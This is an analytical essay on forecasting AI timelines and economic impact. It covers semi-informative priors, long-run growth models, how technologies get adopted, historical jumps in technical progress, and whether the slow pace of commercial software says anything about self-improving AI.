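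The start date matters less, at least when trials are calendar years. With k = 300, starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were first trying to represent reasoning with symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people were already trying to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but this gives years with almost no technological progress the same weight as recent ones. If each year counts in proportion to economic growth, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to about 220 trials and the chance rises to 2.7%.

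When Davidson measures trials by computation, he gives half the weight to late start dates, which he bases mostly on the biological anchors that Cotra also used. This raises his central estimate under that definition from about 10% to 15%.

### Combining reference classes

A forecaster who can't decide between several values of k can give each a weight and update the weights with Bayes' rule. To do this, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of what actually happened under that value of k, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. If what happened was n failures in a row, that probability is (k − 1)/(n + k − 1).

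Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's rule (k = 2), Davidson's optimistic and cautious estimates for ambitious technologies (k = 50 and k = 300), and the lowest probability in his preferred range (1/1000, so k = 1000). If AGI does not arrive in the last weeks of 2026, there will have been seventy failures.

| k | Weight in 1956 | Probability of 70 failures | Weight after 70 failures | Chance in 2027–2036 |
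|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 25% | 41% | 19% | 7.8% |
| 300 | 25% | 81% | 37% | 2.6% |
| 1000 | 25% | 93% | 43% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a ten-year chance of about 3%, compared with about 6% under the original equal weights. Laplace's rule now has almost no weight because it gave a high probability to early success, which did not happen. The data provide much less evidence for choosing between 300 and 1000, since seventy failures are unsurprising under either.

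A forecaster has to adjust the weights. Davidson gives the example of a button that either makes a popping sound on half of all presses or never makes one, with equal weight on each possibility. Someone who never adjusts the weights gives every press a 25% chance of a pop, and so gives three silent presses in a row a chance of 0.75³, or 42%. But the same person believes there is a 50% chance that the button never pops, which means the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%.

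Davidson's own central estimate combines the three definitions of a trial, with initial weights of 30% on calendar years, 30% on research, 30% on computation and 10% on AGI being impossible. After adjusting for the failures up to 2020, he gets 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%.

### What counts as a failure

All of these calculations count every year without AGI as a complete failure, however much AI improved that year. The weights in the table can therefore only move toward larger values of k, and the mixture's chance of AGI in the following year has fallen from 13% in 1956 to 0.3% now.

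Davidson leaves out partial progress because people disagree about how to measure it, and he wants a starting point that doesn't depend on any one measure. He does show one way to account for some of it. A forecaster in 2021 might have looked at the AI of the day and ruled out AGI before the end of 2025. That would lower Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

Evidence about progress can also raise the estimate. To move from 3% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about 33 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Karnofsky uses Davidson's results this way, to set a burden of proof. He gives about a 50% chance by 2060 and two thirds by 2100 to AI that can automate the work needed to advance science and technology, which may be a little easier than AGI. Reaching those figures from Davidson's 13% and 20% takes evidence seven or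 eight times as likely if such AI arrives by those dates as if it doesn't. Karnofsky doesn't think this burden is enormous, and he is probably right, because several independent, moderately strong pieces of evidence could together meet it.

Knowing which steps remain can matter as much as the choice of k. Suppose AGI needs three independent abilities, and after 64 years of effort researchers have achieved none of them. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of the three were already achieved, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 20%. Most of the disagreement about AGI is over which of these situations is closer to the truth, which the semi-informative prior cannot resolve.

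### Mathematical conjectures as a class whose rate changed

AI Impacts studied how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open. It found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. If that rate stayed constant, about half of any group of open conjectures would remain open after 118 years. Davidson thought this class had the best data of the four, although he doubted that solving a conjecture was much like developing AGI.

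Then in 2026 AI solved hundreds of important open problems and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859. With k = 170 and 166 failed years, the rule would have given the hypothesis a 1/336 chance, or about 0.3%, of being proved in 2026. One such surprise would be only weak evidence against the old rate, since mathematicians have many old conjectures and some will be solved in any decade. But hundreds of solutions in a year are much harder to reconcile with that rate.

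These solutions don't establish a new rate, because we don't know how many problems AI attempted without success, and most of the solved ones were probably less famous than those AI Impacts studied. But anyone who used 1/170 in early 2026 to forecast which conjectures would still be open at the end of the year was relying on a century or more of good data that had just stopped applying. Counting the hours mathematicians work would not have helped, because most of the additional effort came from machines.

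Putting a higher rate for conjectures into the AGI forecast would also be a mistake. The class of conjectures was useful because it showed how long people take to reach difficult intellectual goals. A rate measured in 2026 would partly reflect how capable AI has become, which is evidence that Davidson's method excludes. A forecaster should consider that evidence directly and count it only once.

### Objections and replies

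Robin Hanson, one of the reviewers of Davidson's report, begins his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered throughout the text. The complaint is partly fair to Davidson. His summary says that the first-trial probability matters most, but much of the reasoning for setting it at 1/300 is in supplementary documents.

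When Open Philanthropy announced the report on a discussion forum, one reader defended Laplace's rule. The reader argued that a high starting probability might not have seemed absurd in 1956, because the participants at Dartmouth were extremely optimistic. The reader added that if one rules out AGI before 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, which is within Davidson's range. Davidson replied that his own estimate also falls, to about 4%, if one rules out AGI through 2028. He accepted that the optimism at Dartmouth was some reason for a higher starting probability, but not for one as high as 50%. He knew of few cases, if any, in which such a transformative technology had come from so little effort.

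Davidson also distrusted Laplace's rule because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether a trial lasts a day, a year or thirty years. In the report, the rule gives AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years if each trial lasts a year, and 99% if each lasts a month. The reader pointed out that trial length hardly affects forecasts made today, after so many failures. Davidson agreed but still took the result as a sign that something was wrong with the rule. His own version avoids the problem because a forecaster who chooses a shorter trial also chooses a lower first-trial probability.

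The rule also works badly once a forecaster allows some chance that AGI is impossible. Suppose the forecaster starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule. After 64 failures, the weight on impossibility rises to about 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 1%. (Davidson's reply gives slightly different figures, 92% and 1.6%.) If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. The lower starting probability leads to a higher forecast because it makes the failures less surprising, so they are weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

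The same reader suspected that this method might count the same evidence twice. We call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it yet, and the method lowers the first-trial probability for that ambitiousness, then updates on the failures to build it. Davidson answered that AGI would have counted as highly ambitious even in 1956, because it would automate nearly all labor. But he conceded that hindsight might have made his preferred range too conservative. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 roughly doubles the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4% to 9%.

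Another objection is that research isn't a series of identical trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, whatever the formula implies, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson therefore tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. These models make early success much less likely and later success more likely. For k = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. These figures are based only on the fact that at least one achievement is missing, and would change a lot if the forecaster knew how many remained.

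Davidson argues that the method can give AGI a noticeable chance without doing the same for the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold, because the inputs would be very different. People tried to make the stone for far longer, hardly anyone is trying now, and a forecaster should start with much more weight on its being impossible. This distinguishes the two cases, but it also shows how much the result depends on the forecaster's judgment.

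He has a weaker answer to the objection that the method may be insensitive to what it is forecasting. Replacing AGI with a somewhat easier or harder goal should change the date, but a judgment as rough as "about 1/300" might stay the same. He also hasn't shown that the method would have worked in the past. He suggested testing whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated for technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but left that test for future research.

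## Economic growth and technology adoption as comparisons

Records of past research projects help forecast when someone will build AGI. Transformative AI also has to change the world, so forecasters also look at the history of economic growth and of earlier inventions. The growth record alone supports opposite forecasts, depending on how far back the data go.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

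Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, and other leading economies have grown at similar rates. Extending this trend gives about the same growth rate until 2100, or a slightly lower one as population growth slows. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, on whether growth could become far faster, describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. The survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

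Over the longer record, however, growth has accelerated. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%, a rate at which output doubles in under three years. Davidson calls growth above that rate explosive. If each tenfold rise takes much less time than the last, explosive growth could be only decades away.

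AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which of these records should get more weight. The recent data are more accurate and come from an economy more like today's. But a record that starts in 1870 contains no large change in the growth rate of the leading economies, so it can't show how often such changes happen.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided the last two million years into periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. These are the doubling times of world output in his preferred model, from a revision in 2000:

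| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

The first speed-up compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years. If a fourth mode of growth is faster than industry by any one of these three factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

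That range is narrow only because it comes from one model. Hanson's other model, which adds four growth curves together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it allows a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The starting date of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

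The preferred model's prediction for 2020 can now be checked. Its doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is much shorter than any the world has seen, because in the model the industrial mode is still replacing the farming mode, and the two become equal in 2020. Growth should then be halfway between their rates, or about 5.7% a year, but actual growth was around 3%. The simpler model did better in an earlier test, in which Hanson used only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

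### Roodman's fitted curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve instead. Leaving out random shocks and a small constant, his equation is

growth rate = s × (world output)^B.

Growth is steady if B is zero and speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so by this rule the next doubling takes 13 years and the one after that takes nine. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and output becomes infinite around 2060.

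In 1960, three researchers applied the same kind of equation to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2019, population growth had instead slowed to about 1% a year.

Roodman's main advance was to build random shocks into the growth process, which gives a probability for each date. Using data from 10,000 BC onward, the median year for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Versions that start a million years ago give 2041 or 2060, depending on how many data points they include after 1950. Roodman doesn't think output can become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could grow enormously or collapse.

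The standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, and there are good reasons to suspect it is. When Roodman used only data through 2000, the median predicted year for the explosion was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it back 16 years, to 2047. Output growth was above the model's median for much of the industrial revolution and has been below it since 1960.

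Roodman's model gave a median growth rate of 7% for 2020, more than twice the actual rate. Davidson built a variant that starts from observed growth. The median year in which growth first exceeds 30% is 2043 in Roodman's version (80% interval 2034 to 2065) and 2082 in Davidson's (2035 to 2870).

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson explains both records with one theory. Twice as many workers with twice as many factories can make twice as much. If they also have better ideas, they make more than that, because everyone can use the same idea at once. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880 this feedback loop stopped in the richer countries, where families began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI that could replace human workers would restore it, since people could use extra output to build more AI systems.

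If this theory is right, Roodman's dates don't apply to an economy that still depends on human workers. Growth would speed up again only after AI could replace them, and the growth record can't show when that will be. Davidson put the chance of such AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth would follow if it did at more than one in three. He therefore concluded that the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 10%, though elsewhere in his report he put it at about 30%.

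Some evidence for the theory comes from five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. The economist Michael Kremer found that their levels of technology in 1500 were in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 120, but the regions also differed in many other ways.

The main rival explanation is a single step up in growth around the industrial revolution, and the early data are too poor to rule it out. Roodman's population figures could be off by 75% for the year 1 and by 100% for 10,000 BC. He assumed that income per person was $400 a year in 10,000 BC, and estimated most later values by assuming that it rose with population. Income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in his series world income per person falls.

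Setting every figure to the top or bottom of its range moves Roodman's median only to 2043 or 2050. This shows less than it seems to, because growth was certainly much slower in the distant past and any curve of this kind fitted to the data will therefore accelerate. The theory needs growth to have risen smoothly before about 1500, which is uncertain.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned this in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He thinks the early pattern was probably too messy for any simple equation to describe. In the discussion that followed, Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. But he pointed out that this isn't necessarily reassuring, because Hanson's modes are also episodes, and if their pattern holds, another could follow soon after the next one.

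### Bottlenecks

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. One of the arguments in favor doesn't depend on new ideas. If a human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough computing to match one worker cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, the argument fails at those prices, though computing keeps getting cheaper.

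The most important objection is that a few tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, a fraction f of tasks still needs people while AI does the others in unlimited amounts. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that falls further below zero as it gets harder to make up for one task with more of another. If 10% of tasks remain and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. If 25% remain and ρ is −2, it rises only eightfold. Spread over ten years, the first rise averages 58% a year and the second 23%. Either would transform the economy, but only the first counts as explosive. The model is also generous to AI. If AI supplies only nine times as much work as people did on the tasks it takes over, output can't rise more than tenfold, even when AI does everything.

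Other objections concern land, energy and regulation. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and sunlight carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use, so land and energy may not limit growth until output is many times larger. Regulation might delay AI, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that it could do so everywhere for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial advantage by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got around both bans.

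The slow spread of automation seems a stronger objection. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output averages only 12% a year if it takes 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think such a long delay is implausible. Automating everything might take up to ten orders of magnitude more training computation than building the first AI with a noticeable effect on the economy, but they expect better hardware and software to close that gap in at most 30 to 40 years. They add that growth could become explosive even after a longer delay, because automating the last tasks would remove the remaining bottlenecks and so add the most to output.

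Erdil and Besiroglu judge most of the nine objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but several unlikely obstacles can add up. If each had an independent 15% chance of being decisive, there would be only a 23% chance that none was. They warn against this calculation because several objections depend on the same value of ρ and would succeed or fail together. Overall, they estimate about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth happen this century, compared with Davidson's estimate of about 30%. Both reports rely on similar growth models, so much of the difference probably comes from judgment.

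### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the history of technology adoption is a better guide than growth models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. The spread can take decades even when the invention is quick, because people and organizations have to change how they work.

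The first public electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved little. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, which required new buildings, skills and ways of managing.

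On this view, a forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly and still expect the economic effects decades too early. Evidence up to late 2026 partly fits this view, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected but has had no large visible effect on economic growth or employment.

AI is still used for too little work to have a large effect on economic growth. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work. If people did that work a third faster as a result, output would be about 1.9% higher, or 0.6% for each of the three years after ChatGPT's release. Growth often varies by more than that from year to year, so the effect would be hard to detect.

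Spending on AI has risen much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. The leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold during 2025, and revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. This may be partly because AI needs no new wiring in customers' buildings. However, some customers may be paying for trials that never change how they work.

This growth weakens one objection to explosive growth. In 2021, Davidson accepted that if explosive growth were close, some part of the economy should already be growing by more than 30% a year, and he could find no sector of significant size growing that fast. AI companies' revenue is now growing several times faster than that, but it is only about 0.14% of the $74 trillion that Open Philanthropy gives for world output in 2019. If it tripled every year, it would reach about a tenth of that output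 in four years. A sector of that size that doubled every year or two would add at least four percentage points to world growth, provided it didn't just replace other spending. However, many small industries have grown this fast and then slowed long before they were large enough to affect the whole economy.

AI's lack of effect on output so far can't settle the dispute, because it fits both views. Electricity's effect lagged by forty years, and only four have passed since ChatGPT. Davidson's theory also implies ordinary growth until AI can replace most workers. The two sides disagree about what happens after that. Factory owners and engineers had to work out how to use electric motors, but AI that could do every job could also work out how to use AI, so electricity would be a poor guide to how long adoption would take. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect people to insist on making the decisions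 themselves, for legal reasons or because they don't trust the machines.

### Sudden jumps

Both the growth models and the electricity example involve change over years or decades. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for cases in which a technology improved abruptly. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. A jump of at least ten years counts as substantial, and one of at least 100 years counts as large.

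AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found a substantial jump in 20 and a large one in 15. Some of these trends were so irregular that a jump meant little. Excluding those cases, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one clear, large jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, when the fastest ships took over a week to cross. Ships were still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before one first had the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919. The record for crossing speed then rose about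 fourfold at once. The computer-chess ratings that AI Impacts studied, from 1984 to 2018, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

AI Impacts treats its figure of 32% as only a loose upper limit on the share of technology trends that jump, because it deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, starting from famous inventions such as the cotton gin. Imagine 1,000 trends from which researchers pick the 38 most promising and find clear, large jumps in 12. The true share is 1.2% if the other 962 contain none, and about 32% if the researchers were no better than chance at picking. The sample can't show where in that range the true share lies. Even in this sample, each trend had only about 0.001 clear, large jumps per year, which implies about a 1% chance per decade.

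The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for comparison. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of a steady trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating one like Roodman's. The accelerating curve reached infinite ship size by the late 1860s, but no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

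Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them very hard to find in a field that already moves fast. In March 2025, AI's time horizon on software tasks was about an hour and had been doubling every seven months. A substantial jump requires at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, which here is 17 doublings. The next model would have had to complete tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work. AI could therefore change very abruptly by ordinary standards without a jump that AI Impacts would count.

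A smooth technical trend may still have abrupt effects. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in terms of world output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This would give the world a few years of roughly 19% annual growth as a warning. Yudkowsky expects output to stay close to its trend until AI abruptly ends it. He argues that a system can have nearly all of its successor's technology but hardly any of its impact, as was true of the first nuclear reactor an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction. Most of AI Impacts' trends measure technical performance, so we can't use them to tell who is right.

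### The question each comparison can answer

These records seem to conflict mainly when people use all of them to forecast the same thing. Each is better suited to a narrower question:

| Comparison | Question it can help answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in leading economies since 1870 | How fast will output grow while people still do most of the work? | How long will that last? |
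| World output over 10,000 years | Can growth become many times faster than it is now? | When would it do so? |
| Growth models with AI workers | What could happen to output if AI can replace nearly all labor? | When will AI be able to, and which bottlenecks will bind? |
| Electricity and other past technologies | How long do people and organizations take to make good use of an invention? | How long would it take if AI did the reorganizing? |
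| Jumps in technical trends | Roughly how often, at most, does a technology leap far ahead of its trend? | How abrupt would the economic effects be? |

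## Whether slow progress in commercial software tells us about self-improving AI

Some forecasts of very fast change depend on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Ordinary software is an obvious comparison, because programmers have used programs to write better programs for decades, and no company has left the rest of the world behind by doing so. Set out in steps, the argument is:

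1. Programmers have long used software to make better software.
2. Commercial software has nevertheless improved slowly.
3. AI that improves AI would be another case of the same thing.
4. So AI that improves AI won't lead to runaway progress.

Most of the dispute is over whether self-improving AI is comparable to commercial software. But the claim that software has improved slowly also needs checking, because it is true of only some software.

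### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made an early version of this argument in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000. He was answering futurists who expected ever cheaper hardware to produce superhuman machines by about 2020. Lanier accepted the hardware trend but saw a "reverse Moore's Law" in software, which got slower and more bloated as processors got faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was much faster in every respect, but the same job ran overnight.

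Lanier gave several reasons for software's slow progress. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the time needed to solve it. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them. Small incompatibilities also break software, so programmers spend more and more of their time keeping old code working. Lanier admitted that speech recognition, translation and databases had improved. But if the past half century of software was a guide to the next, he wrote, computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers".

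About halfway through that half century, part of this forecast has failed. AI isn't superintelligent, but it works semi-autonomously and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes a related argument that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They proposed a "complexity brake", in which progress slows because the more scientists learn about a complicated system, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their case that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration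 of science. Developers have since built capable language models without that understanding, so the doubts about neuroscience matter less now. The complexity brake could still apply to any kind of research, including AI research.

Robin Hanson's version is the most relevant to self-improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the essays in which the two argued about it in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and repeats the process until it can undercut most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools do improve one another, but that favorable bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

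The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds with cities, arguing that nobody expects a brilliant theory to let one group design a vastly better New York from scratch, because a city works well by getting many details right.

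Engelbart's case is good evidence that a small team with better office tools can't outpace a whole industry. It is weaker evidence about whether the whole industry could speed up, and people who argue from commercial software often confuse these two questions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that the self-improvement loop had never closed, because the people designing the tools stayed the same. Engelbart's software made it easier to type and rearrange text, but good ideas still came from brains that software couldn't change. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with a typewriter, Yudkowsky wrote, an expected gain of 20% would become 2%. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own methods speeds up the total by 0.5%.

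Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern tools had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at making better tools. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine instructions. If programmers run the compiler on its own source code, it may become 50% faster. Compiling it again makes it no faster, because the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements. So even a large productivity gain matters for self-improvement only if it leads to further gains.

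Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to history. Natural selection produced human brains, which stayed roughly the same while they produced science and technology. Science and technology did not redesign the brain, but an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would use what it learned to improve how it thinks. He compared the difference to two ways of using a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth, so the first owner's returns are a poor basis for forecasting the second's.

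A closed loop can stall instead of exploding. Yudkowsky's own example of failure is EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then stalled. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of consistent failure to build AI that improves itself indefinitely, an idea critics called the "bootstrap fallacy". These attempts resemble self-improving AI more closely than any commercial product does. But the programs were far less capable than the people who wrote them, so their failure is weak evidence about AI that can do research as well as its designers.

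Lanier had anticipated part of Yudkowsky's reply. He suspected that some of software's problems were systemic and "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code". He also thought that whatever changes quickly may be unable to change much, as germs quickly adapt to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If he is right, replacing human programmers would leave much of the difficulty in place. We can't tell from the commercial record whether slow progress came from the limits of programmers or from the nature of software, because until recently all the programmers were human.

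### How slow software progress has been

Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, once estimated that better compilers make programs run only about 4% faster each year. Algorithms in general have improved much more quickly, with a median gain of 28% a year on large problems, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Close to half of algorithm families hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. The table also includes the commercial optimization software that Cotra used for her forecast.

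| Software | Gain in efficiency per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | 1.04× | 18 years |
| Algorithms in general, median for large problems | 1.28× | 2.8 years |
| Commercial optimization software, 1996–2017 | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Training of language models, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 3.6 months |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI and has an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Estimates vary so much because developers often don't publish how much computation they used, and because most benchmarks become too easy before anyone can measure a long trend. Small samples can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million times a year. Epoch AI still trusts the general conclusion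 of several-fold progress each year, because different methods and individual comparisons agree on it.

All the rates in the table measure the computation needed for a fixed task. Lanier was complaining about whole products, which can get slower while their algorithms improve. Companies often use faster hardware to add features or handle more data instead of finishing the old task sooner. They may also improve a program's reliability, which speed tests don't measure. Some delays are organizational. Yudkowsky mentions the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which ended up as a couple of hundred lines of code after 43 people at Microsoft had a say in it for over a year.

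None of these quantities quite measures what matters for self-improvement. A program that schedules airline crews twice as fast doesn't help anyone write the next version. The relevant measure for ordinary software would be how much faster programmers can improve their tools, and for AI, how much useful research a system can do with a given amount of computation. The amount of research depends partly on new abilities, which are hard to express as gains in efficiency. For example, the change from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT made the model much better at informative conversation, and Forethought doubts that anyone can say how much progress that represents.

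### What a record of progress can show

A simple growth model makes it clearer what the past can tell us. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does per unit of computation. Let L be human research effort, and let f be the share of research that the software does itself. If the amount of computation is fixed,

growth rate of A = c × (L^(1−f) × A^f)^a × A^(−b).

The expression in parentheses is total research effort, with people weighted by 1 − f and software by f. Doubling that effort multiplies the pace by 2^a, which is usually less than two because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The complexity brake, b, divides the pace by 2^b each time efficiency doubles, because the easiest improvements are gone. The constant c sets the overall speed.

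Collecting the powers of A gives A^(af − b). If the number of people stays the same, progress therefore accelerates only when af is greater than b, or

f > b/a = 1/r,

where r = a/b is the returns to research, the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 1.2, software has to do more than 83% of the research. If r is 0.8, the required share is 125%, so acceleration never happens, even with full automation.

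Forethought illustrates full automation with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers reach it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waits keep shrinking, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the waits grow from two months to three and then to four and a half. The waits stay the same if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

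In commercial software, people have done nearly all the research, so f has been close to zero. When f is zero and human effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually doubles r times for each doubling of effort. So we can estimate r from the past, but only if we know both how fast effort grew and how fast the software improved.

The slow progress of compilers is compatible with automated research either slowing down or accelerating, depending on how fast research effort grew. Employment and degrees in computing in the United States grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. If compiler research grew at that rate, effort doubled about every ten years and speed every 18, which makes r about 0.6. Fully automated compiler research would then slow down. But if the number of compiler researchers had not grown at all, steady progress of 4% a year would mean that improvements weren't getting any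 harder to find. In that case b would be zero, and even a little automation would make progress accelerate.

Fast progress is just as ambiguous. With effort growing 7% a year, a halving of solving time every 13 months implies an r of about 9. If effort had grown much faster, r would be much lower.

Even a perfect estimate of r from past data would not show what happens when the automated share is high. The next table shows how many times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of human effort. In this model, that number is r(1 − f)/(1 − rf).

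| Share of research that software does | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| 100% | Progress keeps slowing down | Progress keeps speeding up |

Going from no automation to 10% hardly changes either column. The software industry would show no sign of a feedback loop during those years, even if r were high enough for an explosion later. The lack of runaway progress so far is therefore very weak evidence against it in the future.

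The table also shows a limit to Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement should either stall or explode. The claim is nearly true under full automation, because steady growth then requires r to be exactly 1. But developers may automate research gradually, and steady growth is an ordinary result as long as people still do enough of the research.

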